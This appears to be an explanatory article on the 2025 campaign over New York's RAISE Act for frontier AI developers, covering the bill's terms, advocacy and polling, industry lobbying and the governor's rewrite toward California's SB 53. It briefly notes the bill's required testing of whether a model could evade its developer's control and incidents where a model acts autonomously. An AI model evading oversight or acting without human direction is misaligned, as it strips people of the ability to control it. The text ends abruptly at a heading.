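# The campaign urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign New York's RAISE Act

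## What the RAISE Act required and how a New York governor can change a bill

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York State law that sets safety duties for companies developing the most advanced AI models. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and over the next six months AI safety researchers, parents' groups and technology watchdogs pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, and towards the end to sign it unchanged. She signed on 19 December 2025, but in exchange for significant changes that brought the law close to California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

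Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing safety staff who raise concerns. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million.

### The sponsors and their reasons

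Two Democrats sponsored the New York bill, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who holds a master's degree in machine learning and spent several years at the data company Palantir. Their case began with the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI developers gave the White House in 2023. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported in October 2025 that Bores argued the companies had since failed to live up to the spirit of those commitments. He said they were not doing the right safety checks and were releasing models without public safety cards, the documents that describe a model's risks. He attributed this to incentives, because a company with quarterly targets to meet or money to raise has a strong reason to cut its safety plan short. He wanted a legal minimum that would also bind the company's competitors.

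Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, made the more modest point that many big companies had promised to write safety plans but no law required them to. That argument is easier to defend because it holds even if every company has kept its word so far.

### What developers had to do

The text that both houses approved, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), is five pages long and imposes duties on "large developers". These were companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing power ("compute") to train such models. The main definition of a frontier model was a model trained using more than 10²⁶ computational operations and over $100 million in compute. MultiState, in *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), expected the bill to cover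 only a handful of firms, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

Revenue was not part of the test, so the bill could have covered a company like Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, which trains models but has little or nothing to sell. Most of SB 53, by contrast, applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The RAISE Act exempted universities' academic research. A company that bought all the rights to a frontier model took on the developer's duties for it.

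A second definition covered distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million. AI companies often make cheaper versions of their flagship products this way, so the rule kept those versions under the law. It did less about outsiders who copy another company's model, because a firm that had only distilled models would still have had to spend $100 million in total to count as a large developer.

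Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe reasonable protections against "critical harm" (the bill's term for a large-scale disaster) and cybersecurity that would reduce the risk of theft or misuse, even by sophisticated attackers. It also had to detail how the developer would test whether the model was too dangerous, including whether it could evade its developer's control. The developer had to publish the protocol but could redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public. The state attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services could ask for a fuller copy, with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer also had to review the protocol every year and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

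The company had to report a safety incident to both offices within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. Actual critical harm counted as an incident. So did theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a critical failure of its controls, unauthorized use, or a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, but only if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

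The clause that mattered most in the later fight was the release ban, a single sentence that barred large developers from deploying any frontier model whose release would pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban applied regardless of the developer's own findings. On its face, a company whose tests had all found no problems could still have violated it if a court later judged the risk unreasonable. MultiState and Transformer both described it more narrowly, as a ban on releasing a model that the developer itself had found too risky. The bill did not define "unreasonable", and Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a think tank, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general chose to read "reasonable". The ban was stricter than anything in SB 53, which holds developers to the frameworks they write for themselves.

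Only the attorney general could enforce these requirements. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for any later one, as well as a court order. The bill gave private citizens no new right to sue.

### The definition of critical harm

Since the release ban, the protocol and the incident reports all referred to critical harm, the definition of that term decided how far the bill reached. The harm had to be very large: "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people", or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to have caused it or "materially enabled" it. And it had to come about in one of two ways:

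- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
- through conduct by an AI model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime under New York's penal law if a person did it. The crime had to be one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and soliciting or abetting such a crime also counted.

The bill added a test for harm inflicted by another person, such as a terrorist who used a model to design a pathogen. The developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in causing the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the damage.

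This left out much of what people worry about with AI. A $2 billion bank fraud in which a gang steered a model step by step would probably not have qualified, because humans were doing the steering. Gounardes promoted the bill by asking whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt, but even a terrible injury to one child was far below the threshold.

### What the sponsors gave up before the vote

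Gounardes introduced the bill in March 2025. Two rewrites followed, dated 3 June and 9 June. They differ greatly, and the second is the version that passed.

Under the 3 June text, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, show it unredacted documents and publish the auditor's report. Developers could not have retaliated against employees who warned that the company's work posed an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company was breaking no law. The penalty for retaliation was up to $10,000 per employee, payable to the employee. Both provisions, which MultiState counted among the original bill's four key requirements, were gone by 9 June. Bores said the whistleblower section was dropped because New York's labor law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct. The audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness.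 Days after the vote, a working group advising California on frontier AI recommended outside audits in its final report.

Less noticed edits narrowed the bill further. Under the earlier version, a developer could be responsible for another person's attack if it had made the attack "substantially easier or more likely", a much looser test than the one that replaced it. The earlier version also required only that a model act with "limited" human intervention, while the final text required "no meaningful" intervention. The edits removed a requirement that a company have a safety protocol before it began training its first qualifying model, and another that courts look past corporate structures set up to dodge liability. But the edits did not all favor the companies. They left the fines unchanged and required that incident reports go to the attorney general as well as the homeland security division.

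So the advocates who later asked Hochul to leave the bill alone were already defending a compromise, one that was popular among legislators. On 12 June 2025 the Senate Rules Committee approved it 20–0 and the full Senate passed it 58–1, according to the roll calls on PRIA's legislative tracking page for the bill, *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. The Assembly passed it the same day. The bill's cosponsors included two Republican senators, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo.

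### Sign, veto or bargain

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the state's legislature had passed. Hochul could do more than sign or veto the RAISE Act, and she had more time to decide than Newsom had.

The extra time comes from a custom. New York's constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill once it arrives (30 if the legislature is out of session), but it sets no deadline for the legislature to send it. By longstanding agreement, lawmakers usually hold a bill until the governor asks for it. When the Senate passes a bill first, as it did with the RAISE Act, the sponsor can request the hold, according to MultiState. The custom helps spread out the work, as 563 bills cleared both houses in roughly the last week of the 2025 session, by the count of City & State (2025), a magazine covering New York politics. But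 it also lets a governor leave the hardest decisions until December. In 2023 Hochul waited until 22 December to request a bill banning non-compete agreements, which had passed in June, and then vetoed it. The RAISE Act reached her on 9 December 2025, almost six months after it passed.

The third option, besides signing and vetoing, is a chapter amendment. The governor negotiates changes with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor. She then signs the original bill unchanged, and the leaders introduce a second bill to make the agreed changes. The legislature is not required to pass the second bill. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) concluded that the deal is a handshake agreement. Legislatures do seem to keep these agreements. After Democrats took over the state Senate in 2019, the new majority passed six chapter amendments to bills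 from the year before. Those were easy cases, since the original bills had met almost no opposition, but MultiState knew of no legislature that had backed out.

Legislators treat chapter amendments as routine. On the day the RAISE Act passed, Senator James Skoufis voted for a bill on labels for kratom, an herbal substance, while telling colleagues that it would likely need a chapter amendment to fix technical issues, according to the floor transcript in the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025). MultiState describes a range from technical fixes to "significant dilutions", and a sponsor whose alternative is a veto has little leverage to refuse. David Carlucci's column in the Rockland County Business Journal is therefore too generous as a general rule when it describes chapter amendments as a way to repair details while keeping a bill's core goal intact.

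Estimates of how often Hochul negotiates chapter amendments differ. The usual figure is about one bill in seven, from a 2024 analysis that Carlucci cites, which put her at roughly twice her predecessor's rate. Bores said in December 2025 that it was one in three. The two figures may describe different periods. New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) notes that she vetoed 140 of the 856 bills that passed in 2025, more than usual, and that the year before she had vetoed fewer and negotiated over more. An analysis from 2024 could not have included either year in full. Counting only the bills she signed, rather than all the bills sent to her, would also raise the rate, but at the 2025 rate of vetoes it would rise only from one in seven to about one in six, which is not enough to explain the gap. The difference is hard to resolve because the state's bill search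 does not flag chapter amendments.

Neither average is a good guide to a contested bill that a governor has left until the end of the year. On 19 December 2025, the deadline for nearly all the bills still awaiting her decision, Hochul signed the RAISE Act along with a prison reform package, a consumer protection measure and other bills. City & State (2025) reported that most of them came with major or minor changes.

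Asking Hochul to sign the bill was therefore different from asking her to sign it unchanged. She could sign it and still have the release ban removed a few months later through a second bill. Asking for no changes meant asking her not to demand that second bill, or asking the sponsors and legislative leaders not to agree to it. This was also the riskier request, because a governor who cannot get her changes can still veto.

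By October 2025, insiders were telling Transformer that an outright veto was unlikely, especially now that California had enacted SB 53, and that they were more worried about industry pressure weakening the bill. SB 53 also gave Hochul a finished text to bargain towards. By then, a letter asking her only to sign requested something she would probably have done anyway.

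## Letters, a poll and petitions, May to November 2025

The campaign for the RAISE Act started before the bill reached Hochul. Nearly 40 AI experts signed a letter supporting it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI models. The letter probably dates from when the bill was still before the legislature, because a summary of the letter mentions annual audits. The bill still required them on 12 May 2025, when eight trade associations and policy groups objected to it in a joint letter, R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), but the requirement had been removed by 9 June. If this dating is right, the experts were writing for legislators rather than for Hochul, and they endorsed a stricter bill than the one she received.

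The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a watchdog group critical of large technology companies, still listed Hinton and Bengio as supporters in November, after the audit requirement had been removed from the bill. Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, also cited expert warnings when the Senate passed it. He pointed to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired and which warned of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI. He also cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model was close to being able to help novices reproduce a known biological threat.

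### Watchdogs, young people and the comparison with social media

Advocacy groups more often compared AI with social media than warned about bioweapons. In a statement quoted by Andrews in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, Adam Billen of Encode AI, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, praised legislators for acting before the harms arrived. The Tech Oversight Project and its cosigners also made the social media comparison in a coalition letter on 17 November, arguing that New York could now adopt the basic protections that lawmakers had failed to enact when social media was new. Accountable Tech (2025), which also campaigns against large technology companies, instead compared AI with other industries, where its director, Nicole Gill, said safety reports, incident reports and plans for avoiding disasters were commonplace. The group said the bill's supporters included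 youth activists from across the country and asked Hochul to sign it immediately.

The comparison with social media is a good argument for acting early, but it fits this bill badly. The Tech Oversight Project said in November that the bill's safety plans would protect people from dangerous chatbots, which it said were already claiming young people's lives. Individual deaths of that kind were far below the bill's threshold. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group for AI startups and venture capital firms, was largely right when it told New Yorkers that the law would do little for the safety of children or consumers.

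Transformer reported in October that labor groups, startups and investors also backed the bill, but did not name any. But investors were divided. Before the vote, a group of venture capitalists who fund New York startups wrote to legislative leaders that the bill could seriously hold back the state's AI sector. Empire Report published the letter as *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*.

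Legal scholars also disagreed about the bill. Kevin Frazier argued against it in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Salib, who describes himself as skeptical of AI regulation in general, replied in *Why do believers in AI regulation so often oppose targeted AI legislation?* that he was puzzled by writers who accept that AI could kill thousands of people, say they want narrow rules against such disasters, and then oppose each narrow bill proposed.

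### The Beacon Research poll

The campaign's most quoted number was the 84% support for the RAISE Act reported in a poll by Beacon Research. The firm interviewed 1,002 registered New York voters online between 15 and 20 May 2025 and found 8% opposed, with a stated margin of error of 3.5 points. Shelter (2025), the head of the firm, published the results in *NEW POLL* on 9 June, three days before the vote.

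| Group | Support for the RAISE Act |
|---|---|
| All voters | 84% |
| Democrats | 87% |
| Republicans | 82% |
| Unaffiliated voters | 71% |
| New York City | 87% |
| Suburbs | 82% |
| Upstate | 83% |
| Black voters | 97% |
| White voters | 90% |
| Hispanic voters | 79% |

Shelter addressed the article to politicians. He reported that 64% of voters would be more likely to back a candidate who supported the bill and 4% less likely, and that 60% thought it would make families safer while 9% did not. He also reported Hochul's job approval as 54% to 41% and presented the bill as another popular measure she could help deliver.

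These figures warrant caution. The article ran as sponsored content, and in it Shelter did not name a client or give the wording of the questions. He has long polled for the campaign committee of the Assembly's Democrats. He described the bill as making companies test for catastrophic risks, "like disruptions to our power grid", before releasing their products. If voters read a similar description with no opposing argument, one would expect a lopsided result. A later petition to Hochul repeated Shelter's description almost word for word. Its organizers may have copied it from the article, or the pollster and the campaign may have worked from the same material.

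The figures by race are also hard to reconcile with the total. Support among white and Black voters is well above the overall 84%, so other groups must have pulled the average down. If the sample had contained only white, Black and Hispanic voters, more than half would have had to be Hispanic. If it was instead 60% white, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% everyone else, a plausible mix for New York, only 36% of that last group could have supported the bill. That is hard to believe when no other group in the table is below 71%. An error in the figure for white voters would be a simpler explanation. If it were 83% instead of 90%, support in the last group would need to be only 78%. The regional figures do fit the total, and the party figures average slightly below it unless the sample contained few unaffiliated voters.

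Even so, a majority for the bill is easy to believe. A national Pew Research Center survey, cited on a New York State Senate page, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 67% doubted that government oversight would be sufficient or timely. Those questions measured general attitudes rather than support for the bill, but the answers lean the same way, by much smaller margins. The AI policy writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supported the bill, conceded in *RTFB* that the 84% support had very low salience, meaning that few voters had the issue on their minds. The 64% figure is therefore a doubtful forecast of how anyone would vote.

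### The industry's case for a veto

Opponents turned to Hochul within days of the vote. On 17 June, two technology trade groups, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), called for a veto. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, did the same that month. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology sector, said on 18 June that the RAISE Act and other new bills would squander the state's position as a leader in AI.

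In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, NetChoice's policy director, Hedger (2025), first argued that AI services cross state lines, so a company could face fifty conflicting sets of rules. The bill's sponsors partly agreed. Bores told Transformer that a federal law would be best but that "the optimal version is one that exists", and Gounardes said that Congress was incapable of passing one. Their answer does not remove the cost of complying with several state laws, but in June California had not yet enacted SB 53, so New York's law had little to conflict with.

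Hedger also objected that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models, and pointed out that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds. CCIA (2025) made the same complaint. The objection was stronger on 12 May, when the associations first used the car comparison and the bill still had its looser test for harm caused by others. The final text covered only foreseeable misuse, so it excluded the "unforeseen, creative misuses" that worried Hedger. Carmakers are also liable for defective brakes, which is a closer comparison for a developer that skipped reasonable precautions.

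His complaint about vague language was stronger. Companies had to judge what counted as an "unreasonable" risk or an "appropriate" reduction of it, and a wrong guess could be expensive. Supporters could reply that many laws depend on the word "reasonable", but trade groups were not the only ones to raise the problem. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also thought some key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill posed a real risk to smaller companies, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*.

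CCIA was most concerned about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Their original developers cannot supervise every user, and CCIA predicted that lawsuits would force many projects to close or leave the state. Numerous lawsuits were unlikely because only the attorney general could sue under the act. But a company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, so a duty to guard against foreseeable misuse would burden it more than it would burden a company that can cut off a customer. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, warned legislators that developers might stop offering advanced models in New York.

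The Chamber of Progress said the bill would be "an eviction notice" for the state's AI startups. The sponsors replied by pointing to the $100 million compute threshold. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group, answered in *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that the spending was counted over a company's whole life, so every startup would eventually be covered. The total did accumulate, but not every startup would be covered, because a company also had to have trained a frontier model. Most AI startups build products on models that somebody else trained. The group also warned that compliance could involve external review, although legislators had removed the audits before the vote.

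NetChoice's constitutional argument got the least attention. Hedger cited *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which a federal appeals court found that California had compelled speech by making businesses give opinions on the potential harms of their websites. He argued that requiring AI companies to describe how they reduce the risk of critical harm raised the same First Amendment problem. The sponsors did not address this argument in their July, August and September statements. One possible reply is that a company describing its own tests is reporting facts rather than giving an opinion, though a protocol on catastrophic risk would contain both. The ruling does not bind federal courts in New York. If the argument succeeded, it would also threaten SB 53.

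The Chamber of Progress told Hochul that nobody had shown an urgent need for the bill, and called it rushed. Bores said he had given the affected companies a draft in the autumn of 2024 and another that December. On 31 July the bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores (2025), argued for its urgency by citing a warning from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming significant and that the world was not taking the company seriously. Three weeks later they pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had voluntarily signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. They said this proved it had always been "a lie" to call such rules unworkable. The signatures were good evidence that large developers could write and follow safety plans, but did not answer the objections about liability or vague wording.

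### Lobbying contracts and advertising

The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, ran the most visible opposition campaign. In June it planned to spend at least six figures on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork against the RAISE Act and two other AI bills, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). In a memo to legislators, the network warned that teachers and domestic violence support providers could face legal trouble for using AI. The RAISE Act itself put no duties on people who only used AI.

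By October Transformer had found contracts with lobbying firms worth more than $250,000 for the year. In one of them the firm J Strategies offered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to champion responsible AI and organizing online petitions. The network had also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising since the start of June:

- Almost $60,000 went on Google ads against the RAISE Act, which appeared more than 6 million times.
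- Between $57,000 and almost $70,000 went on Facebook ads, which appeared around 2 million times. Some of them gave readers a form letter to send to the governor's office.

The contracts and some of the ads also covered other bills, so spending on the RAISE Act alone was lower than the total. The figures also leave out ads on X, which does not publish spending, and whatever other opponents spent.

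Gounardes told Transformer that he had not seen lobbying this intense since social media companies fought his child safety bill two years earlier. Bores said that some AI companies had engaged seriously with his drafts, while Californian venture capital groups had declined to suggest specific changes and then spent money to defeat the bill. It is less clear whether the advertising persuaded anyone. A supporter who had searched X described bursts of hostile opinion columns in June and October in *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a December post on the forum LessWrong. Two of the columns were the same article under different brand names, and many of the posts linking to such columns had drawn no response.

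### How SB 53 changed the request

In June supporters were mainly worried about a veto. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI's o3-pro model for a forecast, and it gave the bill a 65% chance of becoming law in its current form and a 15% chance of becoming law with negotiated amendments. But Bloomberg Government's *Hochul urged to veto AI and social media bills* (2025) noted on 23 June that Hochul might negotiate changes to the bill, which could avoid alienating companies, civil rights groups or legislators.

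When Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, Gounardes and Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsors, presented it as a reason for Hochul to follow. They said the same day that California had shown such safeguards to be "both necessary and possible". The signing helped the campaign because a large state with many AI companies had accepted the principle, which made it harder to argue that any frontier safety law would drive the industry away.

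But the sponsors also said that their bill, like California's, did "a simple, crucial thing" by making the most advanced developers plan for safety, and that the two states could together create a de facto national standard. Both statements could be used to argue for copying SB 53. If the laws did the same thing, New York lost little by adopting California's wording, and identical rules in two states make a better national standard than different ones. The patchwork objection had been a reason to veto the bill in June, and by October it was also a reason to match California.

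Two versions of a form letter on The Petition Site show supporters adjusting to this. In what is probably the earlier version of *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act*, signers thanked Hochul for her leadership during the legislative session and asked her to sign the bill, which they said "simply" required the largest developers to publish and follow basic safety protocols and report major incidents. That is also a fair summary of California's SB 53, so Hochul could have given these signers nearly everything they described by enacting California's text.

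The other version on The Petition Site has the subject line "Don't Water Down the RAISE Act". Signers urged Hochul to stand firm against out-of-state venture capitalists and sign a strong version of the bill. They especially asked her to preserve the release ban, and they praised the bill for setting quality standards for safety protocols. Neither letter is dated, but this one most likely came after the California signing, because in October Transformer identified the same two provisions as stricter than SB 53 and at risk in the negotiations. The organizers kept the petition's title and introduction, which still asked people only to help get the bill signed.

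Both letters cite the 84% figure. It supported the new request much less strongly than the earlier one, because Beacon's published results do not show whether voters cared about a release ban or would have been just as happy with California's law.

Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported on 12 November that technology groups were still pressing Hochul to reject the bill. In the coalition letter five days later, The Tech Oversight Project and its cosigners told her that New York could establish "a new national standard for AI safety". California had enacted its own law seven weeks earlier, so New York's standard would be new only if it stayed stricter than California's.

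## The governor's rewrite and the December 2025 negotiation

The RAISE Act reached Hochul on Tuesday 9 December 2025, and the same day she sent legislators a draft chapter amendment that replaced the entire bill with text taken almost word for word from SB 53. Lapowsky, a freelance journalist writing for Transformer, learned of the proposal from two people who had reviewed it, and City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* confirmed it from a copy of the draft. Hochul had ten days to act, until 20 December, though City & State dated the delivery to Monday and therefore gave the deadline as the 19th.

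The governor's draft had no release ban. Its main duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and it cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $1 million. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, noted that the draft also replaced the safety "protocol" with a "framework" describing a developer's general approach. He reported that people involved in the bill were apoplectic.

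One of Lapowsky's unnamed sources saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto". The largest developers already had to obey SB 53 in California, and New Yorkers can read the safety frameworks published there. New York would mainly gain the power for its own attorney general to sue. That power is worth more than the source allowed, because only California's attorney general can seek the fines under SB 53. But for people who wanted stricter rules, the draft was in one way worse than a veto. After a veto, the sponsors could have reintroduced their bill in January, whereas if two large states adopted the same text, other states would come under pressure to match it. Julie Samuels, the head of Tech:NYC, hoped for that. If New York followed California, she said, "we've just created a national standard".

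Lapowsky's sources also said the draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's during negotiations. Tech:NYC declined to comment on this, and Samuels' public statement favored alignment with California. Both accounts could be true, but the sources disliked the draft and so had a reason to make it look extreme.

Legislators understood the draft as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Three people familiar with the talks told City & State that legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law, so a veto looked likely unless Hochul compromised. A veto would have been awkward for her too, because President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December and she would have been vetoing a popular AI safety bill days later, with an election coming.

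### Parents and callers ask for the bill unchanged

On 12 December, more than 150 New York parents sent Hochul a letter asking her to sign the bill as passed. Some had lost children to what they called the harms of AI chatbots and social media. ParentsTogether Action, a family advocacy group, organized the letter with The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which published it. The parents wrote that if a company discovered a "catastrophic failure mode", such as a model that encouraged self-harm in minors, the bill would require it to hold the model back until it had fixed the problem.

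The bill contained no such rule. The release ban applied only to critical harm, which for deaths and injuries meant at least 100 people. The parents' example did not involve weapons of mass destruction, one of the bill's two routes to critical harm, so it would have had to fit the other, in which a model commits what would be a crime with no meaningful human intervention. New York's penal law does make it a crime to intentionally cause or aid a suicide, and the bill did not require all 100 people to be hurt in the same incident, so a lawyer could have tried to add up the injuries among a product's millions of young users. The company would have replied that a child typing to a chatbot is a human intervening. The parents therefore presented an argument that was unlikely to succeed as a plain requirement of the bill. SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, so the governor's draft would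 probably have ruled out even that argument.

Their example of a model that helps to produce bioweapons matched the bill's provisions much better. But elsewhere in the letter they weakened their own request. They told Hochul that the bill, like SB 53, relied on transparency "rather than prescriptive mandates", which overlooked the release ban, the mandate most at risk in the negotiation. They also assured her that the bill would create no new bureaucracy, but a week later the sponsors listed a new state office among their gains.

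On 15 December, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) repeated the demand. Its director, Sacha Haworth, said that parents and young people were standing firm against lobbying and political attacks by large technology companies.

The LessWrong post that asked New Yorkers to phone the governor made a more careful case. Its author, who had spent about 20 hours on research, suggested that callers name a provision that went beyond SB 53 and ask Hochul to keep it. The author described the differences between the two texts as small but worth having, and conceded that the bill was not stricter on every point:

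- SB 53 covered disasters with more than 50 casualties, while the New York bill started at 100.
- SB 53 clearly applied to the big AI companies based in California. The New York bill covered only models developed, deployed or operating in New York, and the author was unsure how far that reached.
- SB 53 overrode local rules on the same subject, while the New York bill left room for a city to write its own.

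The last point is a drawback only if one expects a city's rules to be worse. The author could also have mentioned that SB 53 makes large developers send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, which the New York bill did not require.

On 8 December, a prediction market gave the bill an 80% chance of becoming law. A heavily weakened version would also have counted, so the figure was little help in judging the chances of what the author was asking for.

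### Fundraisers and an attack advertisement

Both sides had raised money for Hochul's 2026 re-election campaign while the bill was pending. On 3 October Bores co-hosted a fundraiser at a Manhattan restaurant that drew AI experts and software engineers and brought in nearly $250,000, according to a New York Times report cited by San Francisco Public Press (2026).

On the other side, Dayen reported recent fundraisers by Tech:NYC and by Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor who had opposed the bill for months. Public Press, again citing the Times, described Hochul raising money in San Francisco with help from both Conway and Samuels, so the two may have helped with the same event rather than separate ones. Neither account gives an amount, so it is impossible to tell who raised more.

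Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had let the bill sit to collect donations from both sides. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions". The fundraisers are not conclusive evidence either way. Wanting donations would have given Hochul a reason to delay, but she routinely leaves difficult bills until December. The supporters' $250,000 did not get them the bill they wanted, and matching California was a defensible policy regardless of who donated.

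Bores was also running for Congress in Manhattan. In the week of the governor's draft, Think Big, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), released its first advertisement against him. Think Big was part of Leading the Future, a network backed by Conway and funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In the advertisement, Think Big argued that the RAISE Act "hands AI to state regulators" and would lead to job losses in New York. The group spent nearly $120,000 on it, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

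The primary was more than six months away, so Lapowsky suggested that Hochul may have been part of the advertisement's intended audience. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared the governor. The advertisement is very unlikely to have caused the rewrite, since Hochul's staff must have been preparing a full replacement text before it ran or as it was coming out. The threat of the super PAC's election spending is a more plausible influence. Leading the Future had promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 elections, and its campaign against Bores had been public since November.

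Bores's loss in the June 2026 primary is poor evidence that voters punished support for the RAISE Act. The winner, Micah Lasher, had cosponsored it, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC got involved.

### The agreement of 19 December

Hochul compromised, but not on the bill's basic text. Gounardes later told Public Press that her office had insisted on California's model and that the sponsors could not persuade her staff otherwise. He and Bores instead negotiated additions to California's text. They reached a deal on Friday 19 December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025), and Hochul signed the bill that day.

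She gave her reason in an approval memo, arguing that the original text put wide-ranging duties on large models "without adequate specificity". Legislators, she wrote, had accepted "certain clarifications". The longer passage from the memo quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) names only two changes: standardized criteria for the developers' published frameworks and the reporting of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

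The complaint about specificity had some merit, since the bill did not define "unreasonable" risk. But it does not explain most of the rewrite. Cutting the fines by 90% did not make the bill more specific, and the $100 million compute threshold was already a specific number. The amendment also went beyond "clarifications." It repealed the whole article and, by Public Press' count, replaced it with one more than twice as long.

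### The four texts compared

The bill that Gounardes introduced on 8 January 2026 to carry out the deal contains the full text of the amended law (New York State Senate, 2026). *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) contains the wording of SB 53. The only sources for the governor's draft are journalists' descriptions, which cover most of the important terms but not the casualty threshold.

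| | Bill as passed | SB 53 | Governor's draft | Amended law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models | Main duties: frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Lighter duties: other frontier developers | Same revenue test as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Release ban | Yes | No | No | No |
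| What triggers a report | Critical harm, or an incident showing an increased risk of it | Mostly actual death, injury or damage | As SB 53 | Same incidents as SB 53, but a reasonable belief that one has happened is enough |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or sooner if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
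| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Casualty threshold | 100 or more | More than 50, in a single incident | Presumably as SB 53 | More than 50, in a single incident |
| Safety plans | Protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk, with tests described in detail | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | As SB 53 | "In detail", how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects |
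| Distilled models | Covered if their own compute cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule | No special rule |
| Oversight office | None new; reports go to the attorney general and the homeland security division | None new; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | None reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

Under the bill as passed, a company with no revenue that spent $200 million on compute to train one model, using more than 10²⁶ operations, would have been a large developer. It would have had to publish a safety protocol, keep records of its tests, report incidents within 72 hours and hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable. A first violation could have cost it $10 million.

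Under the amended law, the same company is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases the model, it must publish a short report that includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It may not mislead people about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It does not need a safety framework or have to publish any risk assessment. The duties it does have carry no penalty, because the act's fines, like those in SB 53, apply only to large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the fines among the provisions for all frontier developers, but the statute does not support that reading.

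The bill as passed also had gaps. It counted only the compute for a model's final training run, at market prices, and left out salaries and failed experiments. A company that split $200 million evenly between two models would not have been covered, because neither model would have cost more than $100 million. The revenue test, by contrast, counts affiliates' revenue, so a lab with no products still counts as large if its parent company earns enough.

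### What legislators won back

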